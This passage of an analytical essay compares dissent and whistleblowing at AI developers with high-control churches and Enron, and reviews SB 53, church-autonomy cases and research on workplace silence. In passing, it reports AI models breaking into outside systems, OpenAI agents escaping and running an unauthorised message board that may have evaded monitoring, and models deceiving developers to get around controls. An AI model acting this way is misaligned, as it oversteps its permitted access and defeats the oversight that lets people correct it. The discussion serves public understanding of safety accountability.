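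The report covers two companies together, so it's unclear from it how many of the doubters work at Anthropic. "Many" is the sources' own estimate, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues.

Unlike Hubinger and Marks, these people did not give their names. They may have feared for their jobs, or they may have stayed anonymous because they were describing unreleased models, which employees at almost any technology company must keep confidential. An employee could test which explanation is right by posting, under her own name and without technical details, that Anthropic should stop training more powerful models. If she thought the post would damage her career, confidentiality was not the only reason for the anonymity.

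### How a mission can absorb dissent

One reading is that dissent is safe at Anthropic, because researchers said alarming things in public, kept their jobs and heard their chief executive agree with them.

On another reading, Anthropic does not need to punish dissent because its employees share a belief that makes dissent harmless. They believe that somebody will build extremely powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, that most of the others would be less careful, and that it is therefore better for Anthropic to stay at the front. An employee who becomes more frightened of AI can easily fit her fear into this argument. If the technology is more dangerous than she thought, it matters even more that careful people build it first, so her warning becomes a reason to work harder.

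Enroth's groups also took attacks as confirmation that God had chosen them, which nobody could check. Anthropic's argument depends on facts about the world, and it may be correct. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company leads and 10 per cent if Anthropic does, and competing gives Anthropic a one in three chance of leading. Competing then reduces the overall risk by about three percentage points. But if the extra competition makes every company skip precautions and adds five points to the risk whoever leads, Anthropic increases the overall risk by competing.

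So the argument depends on how much worse the rivals are and how much Anthropic speeds them up. Knowing the overall level of danger, which Hubinger and Marks discussed frankly, doesn't answer either question. Coxon came closer to addressing them when he told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at times, and that this could help justify pushing ahead. If staff overestimate how reckless others are, they will also overestimate the good they do by competing.

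There are a few public signs of such elitism. In March 2026 Amodei apologised for a leaked memo in which he had called OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). A single memo that he apologised for is weak evidence of anything lasting. According to an unsigned profile on Frontier Voices, Amodei says he spends about 40 per cent of his time on company culture and speaks to the whole staff every two weeks, at meetings he calls "Dario Vision Quests". These meetings could spread a shared belief very efficiently or give staff a chance to argue with him, and it isn't clear from the profile which they do.

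### What each reading predicts

If dissent is safe, employees should be willing to criticize the company's strategy under their own names, not just describe the dangers of AI. Junior staff should speak about as freely as team leaders, and critics should sometimes change a decision. If belief in the mission keeps dissent from affecting the strategy, employees will talk openly about extinction, but nearly all will conclude that Anthropic should carry on. Its leaders will agree with the critics and keep building. Those who reject the strategy will leave voluntarily, and a survey would find that most staff are not afraid to speak.

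The September episode fits the second reading slightly better. Along with his warning, Hubinger said that Anthropic "is trying its best". Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which explains the strategy but doesn't quite oppose it. Coxon opposed the strategy, but he had already resigned. In an essay published four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi had complained that an earlier Amodei essay essentially affirmed a commitment to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

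Paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing" was premature, since paddo wrote it on the day of Amodei's CNN interview, a month before METR got access. Anthropic had also paused some testing in the summer, after its models broke into outside computer systems. Some people in the industry credited the July letter for the training pauses that followed at both companies. However, Amodei had signed that letter himself, so it can't show that employees can change his mind.

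A staff vote would test the two readings better than more posts would. Anthropic could ask employees whether it should stop training more powerful models for a year even if its rivals continued, once by secret ballot and once with names attached. If 30 per cent said yes in secret but only 5 per cent did by name, people would be hiding their opinions and both readings would be wrong. If the share were high both times, staff could dissent safely and the mission would not be absorbing their dissent. A low share both times would rule out fear as the explanation, but would not show whether staff had thought the question through or stopped asking it.

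To find out, researchers could ask employees to write down in advance what would persuade them that Anthropic should stop. One employee might name a model escaping from a test, and another might name a rival having equally good safeguards. When such an event happened, the researchers could compare each person's reaction with their earlier answer. People sometimes have good reasons to revise a standard, but if nearly everyone revised theirs each time, always in favor of continuing, the belief would be discouraging dissent as threats do elsewhere.

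Departures complicate any such measurement of employees' views. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees think the company should stop, and half of this group leaves each year, compared with a tenth of the rest. After two years, with no new hires, 75 of the 300 remain alongside 567 of the others. The share who want to stop has fallen from 30 per cent to 12 per cent, although nobody changed their mind and nobody was punished. A survey of those who stayed would make these departures look like agreement, so Anthropic would need to record what people believed when they joined and when they left.

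## How the law treats a dissenting church member and a dissenting employee

An American company may have to justify dismissing a critic in court, but a church usually doesn't have to justify expelling one, because judges regard membership and discipline as the church's own business. The employee has more legal protection, but her case can depend on details such as her job description and whom she told, which have little to do with whether her warning was right.

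### Ministers and the courts

Cheryl Perich taught at a small Lutheran school in Michigan and held the title of commissioned minister. In 2004 she went on disability leave for an illness later diagnosed as narcolepsy. When she tried to return in February 2005, the school had filled her post and wanted her to resign. She told the principal that she had spoken to a lawyer and intended to assert her rights. The chairman of the school board listed "threatening to take legal action" among the grounds for dismissing her, and the congregation then dismissed her.

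If a company wrote such a letter, it would give her lawyer the evidence to win, since federal disability law forbids retaliation against people who assert their rights under it. But Perich lost. In *Hosanna-Tabor Evangelical Lutheran Church and School v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the First Amendment bars ministers from suing their churches for dismissing them in violation of employment discrimination law. The church said it dismissed Perich because Christians should settle disputes among themselves. The justices did not ask whether this was its real reason, because they thought a church must be free to choose its ministers for any reason. They left open whether a minister could bring other kinds of lawsuit.

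One federal appeals court has since closed much of that opening. Will McRaney, a Baptist minister, ran a regional convention of more than 500 churches until its board voted 37 to 0 to dismiss him in 2015. He blamed the North American Mission Board, a separate Baptist body that had worked with the convention, and sued it for defamation, interference with his business relationships and emotional distress. Some of the disputed events happened after he left. For example, the Mission Board put a photograph of him behind its reception desk to show that he was not allowed in. In the Fifth Circuit's *McRaney v. North American Mission Board* (2025), two of the three judges ruled that no court could hear any of these claims. They included membership and discipline among the matters that belong to a church alone. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on 23 February 2026, according to Religion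 Clause's *Cert. Denied In Church Autonomy Case* (2026). The ruling therefore stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi but does not bind courts elsewhere.

### Members who leave first

An ordinary member can improve her legal position by resigning. Marian Guinn joined the Church of Christ in Collinsville, Oklahoma, in 1974. Six years later its elders heard that she was having a sexual relationship with a man outside the church. They confronted her in a laundromat, then at the church, and finally on her driveway. They told her to repent in front of the congregation or lose its fellowship. In September 1981 she wrote to them that she was leaving and asked them not to make her private life public. The elders still used a Sunday service to read out the scriptures she had broken, and they sent the same information to four nearby congregations. One elder told her that the church was a family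 and that she could not resign from it.

A jury awarded Guinn $205,000 in actual damages and $185,000 in punitive damages, according to Christianity Today. The Oklahoma Supreme Court set the award aside in *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989) but let her pursue part of the claim again. She could not sue over the three confrontations because she had agreed to the church's discipline when she joined. Her withdrawal letter ended that agreement, whatever the elders believed about membership, so she could sue over what they did afterwards. The same court later held in *Hadnot v. Shaw* (1992) that courts cannot review a church's discipline of people who have not withdrawn, according to Church Law & Tax's *Pastor, Church & Law*.

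Guinn's victory was about publicity and would not help most people whom a church shuns. The Pew Research Center explains that a dispute over shunning is largely about who belongs to a religious community, which courts refuse to decide. In 1987, a federal appeals court ruled against Janice Paul, who had left the Jehovah's Witnesses and sued them because her old friends would no longer speak to her. So the people whom Community Chapel expelled probably could not have sued over Don Barnett's request that members hang up on them. Someone who had already resigned might have had a case if the bulletin had revealed something private about them.

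### Coercive control as a crime

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which made coercive control an offence in England and Wales, does not cover churches or companies. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant repeatedly or continuously controlled or coerced the victim, that this had a serious effect, and that the defendant knew or ought to have known it would. A serious effect means that the victim feared violence at least twice, or suffered distress that substantially disrupted their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years.

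The two people must also be "personally connected", which the statute defines as being married, being civil partners, having agreed to become either, being in an intimate relationship, having parental responsibility for the same child, or being relatives. A pastor and a member of his congregation usually have no such connection, and neither do a manager and an engineer.

The Family Survival Trust, a British campaign group, applies the concept of coercive control to cults. Its *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) defines a cult as an isolating hierarchy with an authoritarian leadership and "a total and exclusive ideology". Few companies would meet that definition, even if Parliament wrote it into law.

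A parliamentary committee in Victoria, Australia, has proposed going further than England and Wales. Its report, *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), recommends a separate crime of group-based coercion. The committee decided against extending family violence law, partly because control in a group can come from many people at once, some of them victims themselves. It also advised against defining "cult" in law, so that the crime would depend on a group's conduct rather than its beliefs.

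The committee's test for telling a safe group from a coercive one would be easy to apply to a firm. People should join voluntarily and know what they are joining, and be able to express doubt without punishment and leave without a serious loss, including the loss of their financial security. OpenAI's exit contracts before May 2024 failed the last part. The threshold for the crime would be far higher. The committee wants prosecutors to show control so pervasive that it suppresses a person's capacity "to live, think, or act independently of the group". Nothing former staff have reported about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic comes near that.

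Victoria has not adopted any of this yet. The government has six months from 29 July 2026 to respond to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026). If it accepts the plan, the state's law reform commission will report by July 2028, and a bill will follow by February 2029.

### What an employer may do

Employment is at-will by default in every US state except Montana, so a company can dismiss an engineer for calling its strategy reckless unless a specific law protects what she did.

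An employee's duty of secrecy also outlasts her job. Guinn's consent to church discipline ended when she sent her letter, and a former member of Community Chapel could tell a newspaper whatever she had heard there. A former AI researcher who did the same could be sued for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or private evaluators.

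Congress has mostly protected whistleblowers one industry or one scandal at a time. After Enron, it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Sherron Watkins had no such federal protection when she warned Kenneth Lay. The act covers Google through its listed parent, Alphabet, and would cover Anthropic once its shares trade publicly. It could protect a researcher at a covered company who reported that the company was hiding a serious danger from investors. It would not protect her for reporting the same danger if the company had described it honestly in its filings.

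California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is broader. It protects any employee who tells a government agency, or someone with authority over her, about conduct she reasonably believes is illegal.

Federal labour law also protects employees who discuss their pay and working conditions or complain about them together, whether or not they belong to a union. Engineers who jointly objected that they could lose their jobs under unclear rules would have a good claim to this protection. A complaint that a model endangers the public is much less likely to count as one about working conditions. The law excludes supervisors, so it would probably not have protected Ryan Beiermeister, who led a team at OpenAI.

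### What makes leaving easier or harder

California refuses to enforce most agreements not to compete. A researcher who loses her job in San Francisco can join a rival immediately, provided she takes no secrets with her, while one at DeepMind in London might have to wait a year on paid leave. California's rule probably does more to make leaving easier than any whistleblower law, because she doesn't have to sue to benefit from it and it applies regardless of why she left.

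Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, has much less freedom. After her job ends, she generally has up to sixty days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country, while a retaliation lawsuit can take years. She may also have to restart an application for permanent residence that her employer was sponsoring.

An employee may think about all this before she speaks, even if no manager mentions it. Immigration law creates this barrier to leaving, so the barrier counts against a company only if the company exploits it, for example by reminding a critic that it sponsors her visa.

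### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest developers. The law contains a chapter on whistleblowers, though most commentary concerns the safety documents these companies must publish. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

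The chapter protects "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
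- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most safety staff probably meet this definition. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, probably would not have met it, and neither would an economist like Tom Cunningham. People who don't meet it can still use section 1102.5, but only to report something they believe is illegal.

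A covered employee can report two things, one of which is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

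She can also report a breach of the law's transparency rules, which may be more useful in practice. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company promises in its framework to test whether every new model can assist with biological weapons, but skips a test, she can report the broken promise without proving that the model is dangerous. She can also report a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

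The law protects her if she takes either kind of report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee authorized to investigate or correct the problem. Companies above the revenue threshold must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Such a channel could have helped OpenAI's old board, which learned of Microsoft's early tests in India only by chance.

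The standards of proof favour the employee. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her report contributed, and a 65 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway because she leaked a document. She wins even though the company's defence is probably true, because clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable.

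If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees. It can also issue a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thinks the law falls short overall but considers its secure channel, protection of internal reports and workplace notices a step forward.

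### The October dismissals under SB 53

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs at OpenAI about nine months after the law took effect. None of the three is known to have sued, so no judge has applied the law to their cases. The law was not yet in effect when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024.

Korbak and Balesni were very probably covered employees. Both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and on keeping models' reasoning readable, and both tasks are closely tied to the risk of losing control of a model. Wang's position is less certain, because a program manager on a safety team may be responsible for managing a risk or only for scheduling and hiring. Her job description and assignments would probably settle this, but they are not public.

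The Hugging Face attack looks like a qualifying subject, since no person was directing the agents. But nobody has reported damage near $1 billion, so Korbak would have to argue that the same failure could foreseeably have caused a disaster, for example if the agents had attacked a power company. A court might well accept that if he had evidence that OpenAI had left the weakness in place. If OpenAI had already fixed it, the danger would be hard to call specific and substantial.

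An employee might have had an easier argument under the transparency rules. If the escape was a critical safety incident, OpenAI had fifteen days from discovering it to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. The agents' unauthorised message board suggests they may have evaded OpenAI's monitoring, but under the law that counts only if it involved deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law. An employee with reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had missed the deadline could have reported that, however much the attack cost.

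Balesni's main subject, whether people can still read a model's reasoning, is harder to bring under legal protection because a company may lawfully design a model that is more difficult to monitor. His concern would qualify if the design broke a commitment in OpenAI's published framework, or if he could connect it to a particular way a model could cause a catastrophe.

SB 53 did not protect what Korbak told METR, whatever the subject, because METR is not a government authority and its staff neither supervised him nor worked for OpenAI. The law requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not protect employees who talk to those assessors. Balesni's discussions with other AI companies were unprotected for the same reason.

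SB 53 does not protect public criticism either. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Even if a court believed them, it could not find a breach of SB 53 on that ground alone, because a post on X is not a report to anyone on the law's list.

Their best claim would probably rest on what they had told their own managers. Balesni says he kept his managers informed, and Korbak must have discussed the investigation with his. If either man warned a superior about a qualifying danger, the law barred OpenAI from dismissing him for that warning. OpenAI would then have to rely on his messages to outsiders as an independent reason for dismissing him, and prove that reason by clear and convincing evidence. To do that, it would have to identify the rule he broke.

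A court would still have to decide whether an ordinary work report counts as a disclosure. Section 1102.5 explicitly covers disclosures that are part of an employee's job, but SB 53's own chapter has no such wording. He would also need evidence connecting his warning to his dismissal, such as a message in which a manager complained about it, and nobody has published such a message.

On the public facts, Wang has the weakest claim, because she is not known to have reported anything to a manager or an agency. Her part in the petition *Pacing the Frontier* would not count, because a petition does not disclose a danger to an authority. She might have a stronger claim under sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code, which bar employers from controlling their employees' political activity. She would still have to show that OpenAI dismissed her for the petition and not over the executive's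 email.

*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three warned of a "chilling" effect. A judge would have to consider that effect if any of them asked for a temporary order. A complaint under federal labour law would have to reach the National Labor Relations Board within six months, by about the end of March 2027.

The dismissals led Nolan (2026) to argue in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that it is still up to AI companies how much they tell outsiders about safety incidents. SB 53 gives the state more information but does little to change this. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. The Attorney General's summary should give a first indication of whether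 safety staff use the law. A low number of reports would be hard to interpret, though, because staff might have nothing to report or might not trust the law to protect them.

### Other laws and bills

| Law or bill | Who may report | What they may report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Congress) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Introduced in May 2025; not known to have passed either chamber |
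| RAISE Act (New York) | It has no whistleblower section of its own, so staff rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and some contractors | Under section 740, suspected illegality or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 740 already applies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

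Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal bill nine months after he wrote to Altman about OpenAI's contracts. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company with authority to act, but, like SB 53, it would not protect a report to METR. Aschenbrenner's security memo is almost exactly the kind of report it would cover. If both chambers do not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

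New York's ordinary whistleblower law is in some ways broader than California's special one. It covers employees who don't work in safety, and the danger they report does not have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion of property. An engineer in a company's New York office could therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same fault. However, the New York engineer would normally have to try to notify her employer before going to a public body.

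The EU directive also protects some public disclosures. A worker may go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Talking to a journalist can then be lawful. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it would probably not help someone working in California.

### Dangers that break no law

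These laws only partly address the concern behind the 2024 "right to warn" letter, whose signers worried about risks that break no law. Section 1102.5 and the EU directive protect reports only of suspected rule violations. SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic and takes one of the three forms defined in the statute. A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed a thousand patients one at a time would not qualify, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people.

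Section 740 and the federal bill have no such threshold, but they still require a specific danger. That excludes much of what safety staff argue about. A researcher may think her company is training more powerful models faster than anyone can learn to control them, even though it follows its framework, reports every incident and warns its investors. She can't point to a particular fault, and her managers may have seen the same evidence and accepted the risk. Coxon made roughly this complaint about Anthropic.

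Legislators have a good reason to protect only employees who report something specific. If the law protected every employee who thought a lawful strategy was too risky, a company could hardly dismiss anyone who disagreed with it, including people who were bad at their jobs. Judges would also have to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, which legislatures have mostly avoided doing.

Even a protected report may achieve little if the danger it describes is lawful. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each breach of the transparency rules, but the law gives no official the power to stop a company that follows those rules from training a model. An employee worried about a lawful danger depends mainly on her company's policy on raising concerns, which the company can change.

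## Group control or ordinary workplace silence: the cases compared

Most employees with a concern don't tell anyone who could act on it, so they never find out whether a whistleblower law would protect them. People kept quiet in the churches Enroth studied and at Enron, but people also keep quiet in accounting firms and universities. Comparing AI developers with high-demand groups is worthwhile only if it explains something that ordinary workplace silence does not.

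### Six tests, four companies

The table grades the evidence that each company failed each test, so "contradicted" counts in a company's favour.

| Test | Enron | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Alleged | Documented for November 2023 | Absent | Absent, but no crisis yet |
| Loyalty | Alleged | Alleged | Absent | Absent |
| Outside criticism | Documented once | Contradicted for evaluators, alleged for nonprofit critics | Absent | Contradicted |
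| Conformity | Alleged | Contradicted | Contradicted | Absent as pressure |
| Penalties for challenge | Alleged | Alleged | Documented for Gebru | Absent |
| Exit cost | Absent | Documented until May 2024 | Documented | Documented until mid-2024 |

Only six of the 24 entries are documented, and three of those concern exit cost.

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to reinstate him within days, so the company failed the accountability test that month. But more than 700 employees wanted him back, which put him in a different position from a pastor whom nobody dares to contradict. OpenAI has since changed its board, so this result applies only to 2023.

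The evidence for Enron's entry on outside criticism is a recorded call in April 2001, when Skilling swore at an investor who had complained that Enron reported its earnings without a balance sheet. This one insult doesn't show that Enron kept its staff away from critics.

The evidence of control at OpenAI is mixed. OpenAI let METR publish findings that embarrassed it, which is good evidence against control. However, AIWI lists reports that OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit critics and built a tool that uses Slack and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relied on public reports and did not ask the companies for their side. A company in a lawsuit may have a fair reason to demand documents from its critics, and almost any firm would look for a leaker. Still, an employee who knows about such a tool may hesitate to put doubts in writing.

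On penalties, Google gets a harsher grade than OpenAI because it told Gebru in an email that her message to colleagues was a reason for ending her job immediately. OpenAI has not said which rules Korbak, Balesni and Wang broke, so its motive remains an allegation. Grading by evidence has an awkward result, since a company that explains its decision can get a harsher grade than one that doesn't.

Another account strengthens the allegation against OpenAI. Nathan Labenz helped test GPT-4 before its release. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says OpenAI dismissed him from the testing project for taking concerns about its size and quality to the board. Aschenbrenner also says OpenAI punished him for writing to the board. The two men had different jobs and raised different concerns, so their accounts support each other. But Labenz had first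 consulted friends in the AI safety community, which could have given OpenAI a separate reason to dismiss him, and he now donates to AIWI.

Many of Anthropic's employees seem to believe in its purpose, but the conformity test is whether they are pressured to believe in it, and nobody has described a penalty for not doing so.

Exit cost recurs most clearly. All three AI developers used contracts to restrict what people could say after leaving, although only OpenAI tied such a contract to vested equity. Penalties for challenge appear at every company except Anthropic, though the strength of the evidence varies. Unaccountable authority and loyalty tests appear only at Enron and OpenAI, so they probably have more to do with particular leaders than with the AI industry.

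The traits that most distinguish Enroth's churches are weak or missing at AI developers. Nobody has reported that an AI developer chose its employees' houses, supervised their marriages or told them to hang up on former colleagues. Staff can read hostile articles about their employer, and more than two dozen people talked to Mills for her report on unreleased models. The nearest thing to isolation is secrecy between colleagues. Labenz recalls a former OpenAI employee who wrote that he often couldn't tell the person next to him what he was working on. Competition is enough to explain this secrecy, but the secrecy also makes it harder for two worried people to discover that they have seen parts of the same problem.

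### Silence in ordinary companies

Organisational silence occurs when many employees withhold concerns because they are afraid to speak or think it would be useless. Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces cause it in many organisations. In their theory, managers who dislike bad news and assume that they know best set up procedures that discourage employees from speaking up. Employees see what happens to colleagues, talk to each other, and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. This can happen without a charismatic leader or any intention to silence people.

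*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the same theory, cites an *Industry Week* magazine survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees from industries including finance, consulting, advertising and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought important. About half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Interviewees most often kept quiet about an incompetent boss or colleague (37.5 per cent) and about problems in how the organisation worked (35 per cent). A fifth had kept quiet about an issue of ethics or fairness.

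Twelve of the 40 feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship, and ten thought that speaking up would change nothing. Fewer people, nine, mentioned being punished with the loss of a job or a promotion. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a label can do a good deal of harm by itself, because coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions, so she gets less help and her work suffers.

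If that is right, it complicates the test for penalties, under which a separate reason for a dismissal counts as evidence against control. A manager might dismiss a critic for poor work, and have accurate records of it, even though her work got worse only because she had spoken up.

The study has limits. Its 40 participants came from part-time MBA classes at one university, volunteered after hearing what the study was about, and were entered in a raffle for a restaurant voucher. "At least once" is also a low bar for people who had been in their jobs for an average of four years. The 85 per cent figure shows that silence is a common experience, but it is little guide to how many concerns go unspoken.

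James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that people also follow rules nobody has taught them. For *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), they interviewed employees of a multinational company and then surveyed working adults elsewhere. Five beliefs recurred: that a boss takes criticism of existing practice personally, that one needs solid data or a solution before speaking, that one shouldn't go over the boss's head, that one shouldn't embarrass the boss in public, and that speaking up harms a career. These beliefs helped predict silence even after the researchers allowed for other explanations.

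An engineer can bring such beliefs from her last job to an AI company that has done nothing to frighten her. The rule about solid data probably silences safety staff more than most other employees, because many of them worry about what a more capable model might do, and nobody has data on that yet.

Ordinary companies also punish people who speak up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them into leaving or significantly changed their duties. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67 per cent of a sample covering 15 industries, with the range reflecting cases that lacked the information.

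A company's dismissal of someone who challenged it is poor evidence of anything cult-like. Most employers in these studies were large bureaucracies or businesses with no special mission, and they seem to have retaliated in more than half of the cases.

### What AI employees say in surveys

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) describes a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Fifty-four per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent feared losing equity.

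The 82 per cent figure is close to the 85 per cent that Milliken and colleagues found in ordinary companies more than twenty years earlier. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that AI workers are unusually silent. The survey also counted concerns about capability and accuracy, so keeping quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration would count the same as keeping quiet about a dangerous model. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of three leading developers.

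The reasons for silence are more distinctive. Two-fifths of the AI workers mentioned equity, which hardly features in the 2003 interviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) would help explain this difference. Employees may censor themselves even with outside reviewers when a launch or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone at once. Sherron Watkins described much the same pressure at Enron.

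AIWI has surveyed people inside the leading AI companies. Its founder, Karl Koch, gave early results on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025:

- 55 per cent did not know about a whistleblowing policy that their company said it had.
- Over 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something was a serious risk.
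- None was confident that the government would understand a report and act on it.

AIWI distributed the survey partly through its own network, so respondents were probably more interested in whistleblowing, and better informed about it, than their colleagues. Real awareness may have been even lower. Someone who has never heard of the reporting channel isn't staying silent because they fear using it, so these answers suggest neglect more than domination, and a company could fix much of this with an hour's training. However, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reports that one respondent did describe fear, expecting "subtle, indirect consequences" for making a report.

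AIWI has since developed another survey with Coventry University but has decided not to compare or rank companies. That may encourage people to answer, but the results won't show whether OpenAI's staff are more afraid than Anthropic's. Koch told Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter about AIWI's campaign for published policies. He would not name the company, so the letter can't be used as evidence against any of the three.

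HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports a survey in which three in ten employees who use AI in their jobs did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour to their employer, for fear of retaliation. Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, ran the survey and has an interest in the subject. Even so, the result suggests that fear of reporting problems with AI extends beyond AI developers.

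### When critics can simply leave

Fear and futility can explain silence only among worried employees who stay. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) explains how a company can have too few internal critics because leaving is easy.

Hirschman wondered why Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the most demanding customers had switched to lorries instead of complaining, while public money covered the railways' losses. He thought schools could decline in the same way. The parents who care most about quality move their children first, and the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it.

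Safety researchers can leave OpenAI about as easily as those customers left the railway. The founders of Anthropic left to build AI more safely, and Jan Leike joined them in 2024. Each departure may have done some good elsewhere, but OpenAI lost a person who would have argued, and nobody had to frighten them for this to happen.

Unlike the railway, OpenAI has no government to cover its losses when good researchers quit, so a believable threat to leave can make its leaders listen. Talk of quitting was enough to end the plan to have governments compete for its technology. Hirschman thought that protest works best when people could leave but have some reason to hesitate. He called that reason loyalty, meaning an attachment that keeps people in place long enough to try to change things, which is almost the opposite of what a loyalty test requires.

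Loyalty can also keep people from leaving when they should. Hirschman described officials in President Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed because they believed policy would be worse without them. Each felt more necessary as the war got worse. Some became official dissenters, whose objections everybody expected and could therefore discount. The risk at Anthropic is closer to this than to any of Enroth's churches. An employee there can say in public that AI may kill everyone, stay to make that less likely, and become someone whose warnings no longer surprise decision-makers.

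Coercive control and easy departure can both leave a company with few internal critics. Few people leave under coercive control, and those who do lose a great deal, whereas many people leave when it is easy and most of them do well. The AI companies mostly fit the second pattern, since Cunningham found a post at METR and Coxon was testifying to a city council within a month. OpenAI had features of both under its old exit contracts.

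### Predictions that could separate the two explanations

We would expect a group that controls its members to demand displays of allegiance even when nothing practical depends on them, whereas ordinary workplace silence only requires that people avoid trouble. Enron comes closest to this pattern, because it had an approved vocabulary and people who used the wrong word were mocked. Almost all of OpenAI's staff declared their support for Altman in November 2023, but they did so in an emergency, with a share sale at risk, and nobody is known to have asked for such a display since. Aschenbrenner's account of questions about his loyalty is better evidence of control. There are no reports of anything similar at Google or Anthropic.

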